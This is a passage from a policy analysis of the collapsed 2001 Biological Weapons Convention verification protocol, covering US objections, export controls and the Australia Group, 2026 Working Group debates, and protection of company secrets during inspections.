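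Mahley had said much the same in written testimony to Congress in September 2000, which Rosenberg quotes. He explained that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention "effectively verifiable". It wanted more openness about dual-use sites, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". Ten months later in Geneva, he complained that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance, the kind of objection Rosenberg called a straw man.

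That criticism is fair, but it answers only one of Mahley's objections. He also said the draft would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, which means it would fail at the modest purpose he had described to Congress. He did not reconcile the two statements.

Pearson and colleagues appealed to the mandate that the members, including the United States, had agreed in 1994. Under it, the Ad Hoc Group was to strengthen the convention's effectiveness and improve its implementation, with no mention of uncovering illicit activity. They conceded that strengthening a ban must include deterring people from breaking it. The mandate also gives Mahley some support. A passage that Dando and Whitby reproduce calls for measures to promote compliance that apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" and are "as non-intrusive as possible". The draft covered a few dozen sites in a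 typical European country, which limited its intrusiveness but left it open to the criticism that it missed relevant facilities.

### Answers to the numbers

The figure of a few dozen sites came from several governments, which had counted the facilities they would have to declare under various versions of the triggers and reported the results to the Ad Hoc Group. Pearson and colleagues list 30 to 50 for Canada, 40 for Italy and 50 for the five Nordic countries together. These figures are compatible with Mahley's thousands because he was counting every site that could be relevant, while the governments counted those that the negotiators thought most relevant. But "almost randomly-selected" is a poor description of those sites, because the draft picked out biodefence programmes, laboratories for the most dangerous microbes and vaccine plants, whose staff and equipment would be especially useful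 to a weapons programme.

A government could still run a weapons programme at a site that was not on the list, but Rosenberg thought that forcing it to do so would be a gain in itself, and cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. MacEachin argued that the best place to hide a weapons programme is a commercial plant, where a large order for growth medium raises no suspicion. If that plant had to be declared and might be visited, the programme would have to move to a secret site and lose its commercial cover.

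Mahley's contrast with the chemical treaty also needs some correction. Pearson and colleagues point out that a plant which could make a listed chemical, but doesn't, escapes the treaty's rules for that chemical. The treaty's inspectors also visit only a sample of plants. For 2000 they planned to inspect 34 of the 429 plants that handled chemicals on the third schedule, or 8 per cent, and only 6 of about 5,500 other organic chemical plants, or 0.1 per cent. If governments declared 2,500 biological facilities worldwide, the draft's transparency visits would reach up to 3.6 per cent of them in a year, a smaller share than for the third-schedule plants but a much larger one than for the other organic chemical plants.

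The same plan, however, had inspectors visiting 25 of the 35 sites that handled the most dangerous chemicals and 67 of the 178 in the next group. The chemical organisation can concentrate its inspections this way because its members know which plants matter most. Mahley argued that nobody could draw up such a ranking for biology, and the draft had no group of sites that visitors would see nearly every year. The contrast he drew between chemical and biological inspections therefore holds, but it is weaker than he claimed.

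Pearson and colleagues answered the complaint that visits would go to the least suspect states by arguing that governments would never accept a treaty that openly sorted them into suspects and everyone else. They noted that the chemical treaty's routine inspections directly affected fewer than 40 per cent of its members, and nobody called that treaty useless for that reason. But they conceded that a state thinking of building biological weapons would probably not join the protocol, because it could not be sure of keeping its secret. In that case, the visits would indeed go to innocent states. Staying out might still have been a useful warning sign, but much less so once the United States had also stayed out for its own reasons.

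### Washington's part in the draft

Rosenberg lists several weaknesses that Mahley criticised but that were in the draft because his own delegation had asked for them. The Americans insisted on exemptions that kept many biodefence sites out of the declarations, and in 2001 they decided to oppose declaring any production plants except those that made vaccines. They were also responsible for the ban on taking samples during visits, and for replacing stricter rules of managed access with wording that let the host government control what visitors saw. Nearly all the other Western governments had wanted a stronger text but gave way in the hope of keeping American support.

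Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group he found attempts to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks disturbing. But Pearson and colleagues also point out that in February 2001 his delegation had proposed restricting field investigators to areas outside buildings and allowing the host government to refuse to let them take samples.

The United States had also supported the general approach for years. It made its own proposals in 1994, and in 1998 it joined 28 other countries in a paper calling for declarations, visits, rapid investigations and an independent organisation to run them. Mahley said in 2001 that the United States had voiced its objections since 1995. Pearson and colleagues reviewed the working papers the United States had submitted and found none that set out those objections.

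This history is embarrassing for Washington, but the inspections were feeble regardless of who had weakened them. It also undermines the claim that no changes could have helped. Other Western governments were ready to restore much of what the Americans had taken out, and the only support for the claim that this would have been pointless was the unpublished analysis of "the most intrusive" inspections.

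Mahley was more critical of his own government after he retired. In *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (2010), which Dando and Whitby quote at length, he wrote that the protocol "was never a priority objective for senior political leadership" in the executive branch. He recalled that American agencies studied other countries' proposals and found that they would not work, which made the United States a sharp critic, but nobody then tried to work out what would. The consequences for the talks were "debilitating". Rosenberg, who regarded Mahley as an opponent of the protocol, had given a similar account in 2001, in which middle-ranking officials were deadlocked for six years while President Clinton called for a quick agreement. The account is probably true, since Mahley and Rosenberg were so far apart on the protocol.

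It also makes it hard to say what another president would have done. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, claimed on 29 July that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Whitehair and Brugger report that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's National Security Council, answered that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Rosenberg attributed the rejection to an ideological belief that arms-control treaties constrain America and cannot give perfect security. Mahley denied that the rejection reflected any general attitude or that lobbying by drug companies had decided it.

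European governments had considered the same draft and supported it. In June 2001, Rosenberg records, the European Union's fifteen foreign ministers said that Tóth's compromises brought an agreement "within reach". A year earlier, the foreign affairs committee of the British House of Commons had asked for the strongest verification regime that governments could agree on and urged the British government to use its closeness to Washington to persuade the Americans. In his news conference, Mahley fairly described his European colleagues as seeing many faults in the draft but thinking it would do more good than harm. He attributed the disagreement partly to differing views of the risks and partly to a "somewhat more rigorous assessment" on the American side.

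### Russia's demand for lists and thresholds

Russia had a separate objection, which it has maintained. Its negotiators argued that the general-purpose criterion in Article I was too vague to support detailed inspections. For example, if an inspector finds two kilograms of anthrax bacteria at a vaccine institute, the treaty gives no figure to compare that amount with. The inspector must judge whether the institute's explanation is good enough, and inspectors from rival and friendly countries may judge differently. If the members agreed on a list of agents and a maximum amount of each, the inspector could check the amount against the list.

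James Revill, writing in Lele's volume, describes a 2023 working paper in which Russia again said the wording of Article I creates "ambiguity". Russia suggested starting from the lists the Ad Hoc Group had drawn up more than twenty years earlier. Varma, India's former negotiator, thinks the Russian argument about the general-purpose criterion had "some merit".

The chemical treaty also uses lists and amounts, but the approach works badly for living things. Revill reports that other governments objected that a list would take a long time to negotiate and would fall behind the science, leaving out new developments. Thresholds are even harder to defend, because microbes multiply. A 1999 paper from the Ad Hoc Group pointed out that a laboratory could go from a permitted amount to a forbidden one within hours.

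A maximum can also be treated as an allowance. A government that kept 900 grams for a weapon could claim to be within the limit, although Article I forbids any amount that has no peaceful justification. Mahley objected in his statement to proposals that would narrow the ban by fixing the meaning of its terms. Varma writes in Lele's volume that American negotiators thought the thresholds would create exemptions for a national weapons programme. After President Yeltsin's 1992 admission, they were understandably wary of a Russian proposal to define what was allowed. Russia may not have been the only country under suspicion. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention.

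Pearson and colleagues agreed with Mahley that the protocol must not redefine the ban, but pointed out that the composite text did not do so, since it used its list of agents only for declarations. That seems the right use for a list. If the list leaves out a new organism, a laboratory may have less to declare, but a weapon made from that organism is still illegal.

### Two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between Mahley and his critics was about what to compare the draft with, which evidence cannot settle. But both sides also relied on testable claims about whether inspections find violators, or at least make cheating harder, and about how much inspections harm companies and defence programmes. Mahley could call the draft worse than nothing only because he believed that visits would reveal almost nothing about a government that was hiding a programme. Even a small gain in security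 would justify the protocol if inspections did little harm, but not if visitors really would carry off a firm's production methods or learn where a country's defences are weak.

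## The demand for open trade in return for inspections

Several governments in the Ad Hoc Group cared more about what their own laboratories could buy than about what inspectors might see. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted the protocol to limit the grounds on which one member could refuse to sell biological equipment to another. Cuba and Iran went further and wanted to abolish the main body through which exporting countries coordinate their refusals. American diplomats thought these governments were demanding trade concessions in return for disarmament, while the governments thought they were asking for something the convention had promised them in 1972.

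### Two promises about one fermenter

Suppose the company making anthrax vaccine for cattle is in India, and in 1999 it wants to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter from a German manufacturer. India can invoke its right to peaceful exchange under Article X, but Germany must also obey the ban on transfers in Article III, which diplomats have read broadly. A United Nations document from the 2011 review conference describes the ban as covering "any recipient whatsoever", within a country as well as between countries. Germany therefore has to consider the Indian government, the company, its customers and anyone who might get hold of the fermenter later.

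The convention's members have never agreed which of the two articles takes priority. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), written by the chairman of the body now discussing how to strengthen the convention, collects their past statements on both. Six review conferences noted that members should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Three of those six also called for "effective national export controls", so that a sale goes ahead only if the buyer's intended use is lawful. A government can sincerely support both statements, but the members have never agreed who decides when, for example, German officials doubt a buyer's stated purpose and Indian officials vouch for it.

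### How the Australia Group works

In practice the exporting country decides, and the main exporters compare notes. In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons that it had made partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Australia invited other exporting countries to bring their separate controls into line, and they began meeting in 1985 as the Australia Group. They added biological agents and equipment in the early 1990s. (Iran, whose soldiers had been the victims, became one of the Group's fiercest opponents.)

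The Group is informal, with no treaty and no power to forbid a sale itself. Its members agree on lists of agents, equipment and know-how, and each member then writes the lists into its own law. Companies must apply to their government for a licence to export a listed item. In 1999 the list covered fermenters of 100 litres or more. In 2002 the Group lowered the threshold to 20 litres, which brought in a good deal of ordinary laboratory equipment.

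The German manufacturer would therefore need a licence for the 5,000-litre machine. Officials would consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the fermenter would be diverted to a weapons programme. They could approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. If they refused, Germany would notify the other members. If the Indian company then tried a French supplier, the French government would be expected to consult Germany before licensing an essentially identical sale. France could still approve it, but the arrangement reduces the temptation to profit from sales that another member has refused, and one refusal can shut the buyer out of much of the world market.

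*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the Group as one part of a larger system. Article III supplies the basic obligation, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) gives it additional legal force, and the Group's lists and guidelines supply technical detail. The resolution requires every state to have export controls, whether or not it belongs to the Group, so since 2004 governments have had little basis for arguing that such controls are illegitimate in themselves. They can still argue about who draws up the lists and whether a refused buyer has any recourse.

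### The case against the Group

The critics had all joined the convention. They argued that a country that joins gives up biological weapons for good, and that unless someone shows it has broken the ban, the other members owe it the exchange promised in Article X. Instead, they said, some of those members meet in private, draw up lists on which it has no say, and refuse exports to its companies on evidence it cannot see. It also cannot join them at will, because the Group admits new members only by consensus.

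Inspections would have made this harder to bear. Under the protocol, a developing country would have declared its laboratories and received foreign visitors, and its companies might still have been refused a fermenter the following week. The draft also took great care over the trade secrets of companies in rich countries. In the last week of July 2001 one delegation complained that such secrets were the concern of "only a few advanced countries" and asked for the references to them to come out of the text. (Mahley quoted the remark in the statement published by International Information Programs, without naming the speaker.)

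The chemical treaty had taught the critics to distrust spoken assurances. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing that treaty, Australia's representative told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the Group's members would review their controls, with the aim of lifting them for states that fully complied. The treaty came into force in 1997, and the Group kept its controls. Its members could reply that they had promised only a review and had never agreed to let anyone else judge who was complying. For India, that was the problem with a spoken assurance. Varma writes in Lele's volume that India considered it a mistake to have accepted oral commitments on transfers in the chemical talks, and that this is why it bargained hard over Articles III and X.

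The critics made different demands. According to Varma, Cuba and Iran asked for the Australia Group to be completely disbanded before the protocol was concluded. A delegation that Mahley quoted, again without naming it, wanted all "parallel export control regimes" dissolved once the protocol was in force. China, India, Pakistan and Iran also made a more moderate demand, that the protocol include criteria agreed by every member to govern national export controls.

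Under the moderate version, Germany could still have refused export licences, but only on grounds that India had also accepted, and India could have asked which ground applied. This would have restricted exporters considerably without leaving them defenceless. The proposal deserved to be answered separately from the demand to shut the Group down, but it largely wasn't.

### The Western reply

Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". Other organisations existed to fight disease, expand trade and promote development, he said, and the United States supported them. He argued that the protocol was meant to be an additional tool against biological weapons, so it made no sense to give up one that already worked to get it. Anyone who expected American flexibility on this point, he said, was "sadly mistaken". In the same speech he announced that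 the United States would work to strengthen the Australia Group at its next meeting, in Paris that October.

The slogan about trade is the weakest part of Mahley's argument, because Article X of the convention promises exchange, and the United States had ratified it along with the rest. A government can want its neighbour inspected and also want the exchange it was promised. Mahley nonetheless professed to be puzzled that countries wanted compensation for accepting measures that would make them safer, especially since the loudest of them probably had the most to fear from their neighbours' weapons.

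A better argument for national licensing is that a member's good standing proves very little when nobody checks compliance. For most of the time the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, no one had formally established a violation. A rule that members must sell to one another unless a breach has come to light would have entitled it to buy fermenters. Refusals also often depend on intelligence. If German officials know from an informer that a vaccine company has army officers on its staff, they may be unable to give the true reason for refusing a sale without endangering the informer, and a vague reason will look like prejudice. Agreed criteria would not have removed this problem, though they might have shown how often it arose.

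The more reliable a clean inspection report is, the less excuse there is for refusing a sale to the country that earned it. The countries that wanted open trade therefore had good reason to demand the toughest possible visits. Yet Littlewood counts China, India, Iran and Pakistan among the governments that worked to weaken the text. The United States had itself weakened the visits, so it could hardly treat them as grounds for relaxing export controls. Each side asked for strong terms on the half of the bargain it wanted and helped weaken the other half.

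Western governments did offer some cooperation. Pearson and colleagues' list of American working papers includes two from 1995 on Article X. One sets out issues to consider, and the other proposes computer networking as a way to implement the article. Networking was useful in 1995, but it did not give countries the means to produce vaccines. Like Mahley, with whom they disagreed on other points, Pearson and colleagues did not want to trade away export controls. They regarded controls on transfers as one strand of a "web of deterrence" that also included the treaty, medical and military protection, and a firm response to any attack. They expected the protocol to strengthen those controls.

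### What the composite text offered

Tóth's compromise left licensing with national governments and gave no international body the power to overturn their refusals. It also left the Australia Group in place.

The Cooperation Committee was the closest thing in the protocol to a body for handling complaints. Varma recalls that negotiators were working out how it might investigate developing countries' complaints about restricted transfers of biotechnology, and counts this among the real attempts at compromise in the years before 2001. The non-aligned countries had wanted a body that could monitor cooperation under Article X, but other governments objected to letting it prescribe new measures or assess whether a particular member was doing enough.

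All this might have got the Indian vaccine company a hearing, but it would not have guaranteed it a fermenter. India's negotiators wanted written criteria, and without them the exporter could still have refused on its own judgment. German officials would have worried that a complaint before the committee could force them either to reveal what they knew or to appear arbitrary. Mahley feared that the new organisation would compete with existing ones and make some of them less effective. Varma writes that Washington felt the non-aligned demands were turning a disarmament treaty into a trade treaty, and that this was one of several reasons for its growing dislike of the protocol.

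### Whether the controls did harm or good

The critics said that export controls held back peaceful biology in poorer countries, and the exporters said that the controls slowed weapons programmes. There is little public evidence for either claim.

The Group's members share their notices of refusal in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how many biological sales they have stopped or how many of the buyers were innocent. Even a full count would miss orders that suppliers turn down to avoid the paperwork and licences that are granted only after months of delay. Smith and colleagues report that scientific progress and the international spread of the biotechnology industry have increased the volume of transfers subject to controls, particularly of software and technology. This suggests that the administrative burden is growing, but most licence applications may well succeed.

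Controls did not prevent the two largest critics, China and India, from building large biotechnology sectors, which weakens the strongest version of their complaint. China has never belonged to the Group, and Varma describes its biotechnology industry as growing during the talks and the country as a major player today. India's industry also grew while India was outside the Group. Controls may have made this growth slower or more expensive, and a small country that makes no equipment could have suffered much more than China did, but nobody seems to have measured these effects.

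Iraq is the best-known case on the other side. In the late 1980s its weapons scientists ordered three 5,000-litre fermenters from a Swiss company, but the Swiss authorities refused the export licence. Iraq then took smaller fermenters from an existing veterinary vaccine plant. It had also bought bacterial strains from an American culture collection and tonnes of growth medium from European suppliers. By January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

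The Swiss refusal probably reduced Iraq's capacity somewhat, but it did not stop the programme. It is an imperfect test of the Australia Group's controls, because the group had not yet adopted its biological lists. If such lists had been in force everywhere, Iraq might have had more trouble getting the strains, but the vaccine plant's fermenters were already in the country. Export controls work best against a state that is starting from nothing, and fewer states are in that position each year. They still have some value, since a delay of a year or two can matter a great deal in a war. But the evidence is too thin to support Mahley's confident description of existing tools as "useful in retarding the threat", and it doesn't show that export controls were seriously harming the critics' industries either.

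### India changes sides

India eventually settled its grievance with the Australia Group by joining it. Varma writes that within a decade of the protocol's collapse, India had moved away from its old position and was dealing directly with the Group. It had a growing chemical and biotechnology industry to supply, and the multilateral talks had produced no benefits on transfers, so it looked for "pragmatic solutions" with the United States and others. India joined in January 2018, not in 2013 as Varma's chapter states.

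Membership did not give Indian companies an automatic right to buy anything, because each government in the Group still makes its own licensing decisions. It gave India a seat at the meetings where members write the lists and a share of the information about refusals. India obtained neither the dissolution of the Group nor the universal criteria it had argued for in Geneva. Its willingness to settle for membership suggests that exclusion had been a large part of its complaint, although it may have just taken the best terms on offer after losing the argument. Iran and Cuba were never likely to be offered the same terms, and they continued the old argument without India, which had been one of its ablest advocates.

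### The same quarrel in 2026

The dispute has continued for a quarter of a century since the protocol failed. The Working Group set up in 2022, which has its last scheduled session in December 2026, is drafting recommendations that include a new body for cooperation under Article X. The body described in its October 2025 draft is more modest than the Cooperation Committee proposed in 2001. A steering group of 20 states would recommend projects, such as training and laboratory support, and a fund of voluntary contributions would pay for them. All the convention's members would meet as an advisory group for up to a day each year to approve the programme and discuss "opportunities and obstacles to international cooperation". Neither group could directly question an export licence.

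Transfers became one of the hardest subjects anyway. Richard Guthrie, in his daily reports on the August meeting (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026), thought them probably the most challenging issue. Some importing countries want to challenge refused export licences, while exporters want to keep the sovereign right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. Guthrie adds that no text on the subject has ever pleased everyone.

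Diplomats called this group of issues "unilateral coercive measures", which CBW Events describes as "essentially economic and trade sanctions". An export licensing office considers one item and one buyer, but sanctions can cut off a country's banks or most of its trade, and so block the purchase of a fermenter that the office would have allowed. Iran and Cuba, both under heavy American sanctions, have reasons to discuss sanctions and licensing together, and the United States has equally good reasons to keep them separate.

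The Working Group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, took the subject out of the full meeting and asked India and Norway to find a compromise. Both countries belong to the Australia Group, which shows how much India's position had changed since 2001. They brought back a text on 21 August. The United Nations transcript of that morning records what happened to it, though the wording is approximate because speech-recognition software produced the transcript.

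Delegates quickly accepted an opening that recalled what earlier review conferences had said about restrictions on transfers. They also accepted a clause urging members to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. They then disagreed over a clause asking members to make their national rules on transfers consistent with the convention, "including inter alia Article 10". The United States objected that the text was unbalanced because it named Article X but not Article III or Article VII, which covers help for states under attack. France, Germany and Japan agreed. Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China replied that the section was about cooperation and that Article X was the article on cooperation. India pointed out that everyone in the small group had been able to accept the wording, even if nobody preferred it.

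Meyer said several times that "the convention" already meant all its articles. This is legally correct, but the delegates were thinking about future arguments. If a company were refused a fermenter, its government would want to quote text requiring the exporter's licensing law to be judged against Article X, while the exporter would want that text to mention Article III or no article at all.

The United States then offered to accept the reference if the text also encouraged members to give assistance under Article X that would support all the convention's articles, including Article III. Cuba said this would open a "Pandora's box". China said the two articles had no direct relation, and Iran asked for more time. A few minutes later Iran proposed a sentence that linked the two articles, encouraging members not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers under Article X. Iran correctly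 said the language came from the seventh review conference, but its sentence left out that conference's call for effective national export controls. South Africa suggested accepting the undisputed words and setting the rest aside, but Iran refused that as well.

In the afternoon the argument moved to the new advisory group. India reported that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany had been on one side of the small-group talks and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other, and that both sides had made concessions. The United Nations transcript shows that they still disagreed over single words. Cuba wanted the advisory group to address "obstacles" to cooperation instead of "challenges", because "obstacles" implied that another government may have created them. The facilitators' draft provided that the advisory group "should" produce a factual report on cooperation under Article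 X. The United States and Germany wanted "may". Iran wanted "will", because a compulsory report would give countries a regular place to record the sales they had been refused. France proposed keeping all three verbs as options for the time being, and the session ended that evening without a decision.

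## Whether inspectors can enter a company without taking its trade secrets

American drug companies feared that inspectors visiting under the protocol would take their trade secrets, even as importing countries complained that they could not buy enough Western biotechnology. Mahley gave this fear as one of his main reasons for rejecting the composite text in July 2001. Ten months earlier, he had told Congress that the American negotiating position would not put trade secrets at serious risk. There was evidence for both views, because several governments had run trial visits to biological sites and the chemical treaty's inspectors had been entering factories since 1997.

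### What a vaccine company has to lose

Negotiators called these secrets confidential proprietary information. For the company making anthrax vaccine for cattle, the most valuable is probably the production strain, a line of bacteria that its staff may have spent years selecting or altering to grow fast and yield plenty of the protein that makes the vaccine work. The company would also want to hide its recipe for the growth broth, its fermenter's temperature, acidity and oxygen settings, and its purification steps. Mahley's statement, as International Information Programs published it, added some secrets that look harmless. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of the market its owner expects and the profit it might make, and a plant's efficiency can come from the way ordinary equipment is arranged.

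Chemical companies also have secrets, but they can hide them more easily than biological companies can. Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce whose department had by then hosted ten inspections of American chemical plants, compared the two industries at a September 2000 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). He said that much of chemical production is already public knowledge, and that the secret part is often one catalyst or technique that a company can keep from inspectors without much trouble. Biological companies, he said, have published far less, and their secrets are spread through the whole plant.

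The difference is greatest when an inspector takes a sample. From a chemical reactor sample, a rival may learn what the reactor contains but still has to work out how to make it. A drop of live culture from a fermenter contains the organism that makes the product, and the rival can grow more of it. Majak concluded that sampling at biological plants was "out of the question". Congress had expressed the same concern in a law of November 1999, which described a single bacterial strain as potentially a large part of a company's investment. Killing the cells before the sample leaves the plant helps, but less than it did then, because reading a bacterium's whole genome took a large project in 2000 and now takes a commercial laboratory only days.

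Companies also feared for their reputations. Majak told the hearing that biological weapons work leaves no reliable signs, which makes a false alarm more likely than in a chemical plant. Mahley worried that a competitor, or a country with an economic grudge, would make an accusation it knew to be baseless. The accused company might have to reveal secrets to clear itself, and its customers might have left by the time it did. (Majak also saw an advantage for industry. If a suspicious disease broke out near an American plant, an international finding that the plant had nothing to do with weapons would be worth a good deal to its owner.)

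### What American companies would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association of American drug companies, did not oppose the protocol outright. In August 2000 some of its members and members of the Federation of American Scientists, including Rosenberg, jointly published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. In it, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues reported that both organisations supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations but disagreed about visits that involved no accusation. The federation considered these visits essential. The association objected to both transparency visits and clarification visits because it thought their value did not outweigh the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

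Other business groups took the same position. Seachrist reports that in a letter of 24 July, probably 1998, life-sciences organisations asked for only "extensive declaration" and challenge inspections. They thought neither kind of visit was likely to catch a violator.

Companies preferred investigations to visits, although an investigation was the harsher procedure and could involve up to 25 investigators instead of four visitors. A law-abiding American company could reasonably expect never to be investigated, whereas it could be randomly selected for a visit in any year. In *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, a 1998 study of what the draft would mean for industry, Dando argued that nobody could sustain a credible accusation against an innocent factory in a well-regulated country. If he was right, the association's position would have placed almost no burden on its members, but it would also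 have removed the only inspections likely to happen in an ordinary year.

The joint paper listed conditions for the American law that would implement the protocol. It said that managers, not government officials, should decide what visitors saw at private sites, because managers know which things are secret and how to answer a question without showing them. The paper also based this demand on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. Companies should help write the declarations that covered them and approve the final wording. The government should publish the names of proposed inspectors and invite comments on them, and everyone who took part in a visit should be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

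The American government could have granted most of these demands without changing the protocol. The demand about site managers is harder to reconcile with it. The protocol would have obliged the government to make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions, so a manager who had the final say and refused to answer could have put the government in breach.

### How the plant would have hidden things

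Managed access came from the chemical treaty, whose negotiators had developed it with help from the American chemical industry. Dando describes rules from the 1998 draft of the biological protocol that show how managed access would have worked during a visit to the vaccine plant.

The company would first have had to decide what it needed to hide. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that escorts chemical inspectors, advises companies to identify their confidential information before an inspection, check their declaration and prepare a thorough opening briefing. A manager at the vaccine plant would have given such a briefing when the visitors arrived. The two sides would then have agreed which parts of the plant the visitors would see and in what order.

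By then the staff would have put away sensitive papers, logged off the computers, switched off the displays that show process settings and covered any equipment that revealed too much. The hosts could limit how long visitors spent in a room and the angle from which they viewed it. In exceptional cases they could admit only some of the team. They had to give reasons for such limits.

The draft also allowed random selective access, in which the hosts let the visitors choose a sample of rooms or documents instead of opening everything. Suppose a plant has 40 batch records and agrees to show any ten the visitors pick. If four of the 40 are false, the visitors have about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one false record while seeing only a quarter of the total. The method works only if the hosts cannot predict the choice and the visitors can recognise a false record.

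Under the 1998 draft, visitors could have a sample only if the plant offered one, and the plant's own staff would then analyse it while the visitors watched. The composite text removed sampling from visits altogether. Investigators could still ask for a sample during an investigation, and a host can agree more easily if the instrument reveals very little. Chemical inspectors can run software that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches. A biological equivalent would be a test that detects only anthrax, after which the staff destroy the sample. A positive result would be useful at a yoghurt factory, which has no legitimate reason to grow anthrax, but not at the vaccine plant, where investigators already know anthrax is present.

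The host country's government would also have seen the visitors' draft report, commented on it and, where appropriate, had information in it treated as confidential.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, objected that despite these measures, foreign inspectors who knew biotechnology would "instantly recognize" any commercial secret they saw. For some kinds of secret this is a good objection. The 1998 declaration form used only broad bands for scale, such as thousands or tens of thousands of litres of a growth medium, but a visitor standing next to a tank can estimate its size. A company can't hide the layout of a building either. Managed access therefore protects a strain very well and process settings fairly well, but it does much less for capacity and layout. Those are probably the right priorities for most companies, since stealing a strain would save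 a rival years of work, while learning the capacity would only give it a useful fact about the market.

The risk to trade secrets also depends on who the inspectors are. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, quotes a British paper reporting that industry had an "overriding preference" for full-time professionals, because they posed much less risk to commercial secrets. Yet the American association wanted to abolish the visits that would have kept these inspectors' skills up.

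### What happened under the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty also has rules for protecting information after it leaves the factory. The organisation in The Hague classifies what it receives by sensitivity. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and its director-general must investigate alleged breaches and can discipline offenders. A special commission handles disputes between members over leaks. Under the treaty, however, the organisation is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process could not expect compensation from it. The draft biological protocol had similar rules, and Dando conceded that in an extreme case a company could still lose a secret.

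Such rules also do not stop outsiders from stealing the files. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car near the chemical weapons organisation with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. They were probably not looking for trade secrets, but an archive of company secrets would attract people who wanted to steal them.

As Pearson explains, inspectors under the chemical treaty can automatically enter the site of a plant that handles chemicals on the second or third schedule, and specified areas within the plant itself. The composite text gave visitors to a biological plant no comparable right. If companies could protect their trade secrets from chemical inspectors, they should have been able to protect them during a transparency visit.

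The first seven inspected American companies that the General Accounting Office studied were all satisfied that they had protected their trade secrets. Jack Brock of the Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the September 2000 hearing that this had been their main concern, and that they had screened documents and shrouded equipment. Most had wanted to keep the inspection quiet, though one wanted to advertise it, and none thought it had brought bad publicity. The companies reported costs from about $6,000 to $107,000, against an official estimate of $54,000 for a typical inspection, but they had counted in different ways and Brock did not vouch for the figures.

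Majak said that in the ten inspections his department had hosted, it had never had to force a company to disclose anything the company wanted to withhold. Pearson and colleagues point out that before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, people predicted it would damage innocent chemical plants. They argue that experience proved those predictions wrong.

Ten inspections are too few to settle the matter. Even if inspectors stole a secret in one visit out of four, there would be more than a 5% chance of no thefts in ten visits. A company may also never learn that a secret was taken. The Defense Department had hosted about 270 inspections and monitoring tours at its own sites by the end of August 2000 with no known disclosure of sensitive information, but those sites were mostly old weapons plants and storage sites.

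A stronger argument is that drug companies already faced much of what they feared. Rosenberg notes that manufacturers make most drugs by chemical methods, which brings them under the chemical treaty, and that challenge inspections under that treaty can also go to biological sites. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that import American drugs also inspect drug plants routinely, and Rosenberg considers these inspections far more intrusive than anything proposed for the protocol. Companies accept them because they cannot sell their drugs otherwise. The protocol offered no such reward, but the industry had already survived inspections by foreign officials.

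### The trial visits

Countries also tested visits directly, so the evidence doesn't come only from comparisons with chemistry. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits that countries other than the United States reported during the negotiations. Half of them involved more than one country or had foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the countries concluded in all 12 cases that visits not prompted by an accusation would strengthen the convention and that hosts could protect confidential information.

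Pearson describes three visits that governments reported to the Ad Hoc Group in July 1996. Britain and Brazil ran one together at the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, a public institute that makes vaccines and antivenoms. The team combined several of the on-site measures that VEREX had studied. Although it had only a short time on site, the team reported that it understood the institute's work much better than it had from the declaration alone, and that the visit harmed no commercial interests. The visit also gave the two sides a chance to correct omissions and misunderstandings in the declaration.

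Australia held a trial inspection at a commercial biotechnology company to learn whether inspectors could check a declaration there, whether the prospect of inspection might deter a violator, and how much an inspection would harm the company. The inspectors chose production records at random, much as in the example of the 40 batches. They were satisfied that managed access would protect the company's secrets and that an inspection need not interrupt production. Canada held its practice visit at a defence research establishment and found that comparing different sets of data was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies. Because the site was a government laboratory, the visit provided little evidence about protecting trade secrets.

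The United States had also run a trial. Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, told the September 2000 hearing that the department had visited an American vaccine plant in October 1995 and that the visit "underscored" how hard it is to deal with advanced dual-use biology. She did not say that the plant had lost any secrets. According to Rosenberg, the United States never gave the Ad Hoc Group an official report of any trial. American companies also remembered that the State Department had badly handled a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant, under a separate agreement with Britain and Russia.

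The law of November 1999 called for a series of trial visits and investigations at American sites to make sure the procedures would protect industry. Koch hoped to hold the first at a military site in late 2000 or early 2001, but Rosenberg was still writing about the lack of American trials in the summer of 2001. So when Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the safeguards were insufficient, he had no American trial to present as evidence. Other governments had presented a dozen trials that suggested the safeguards were sufficient.

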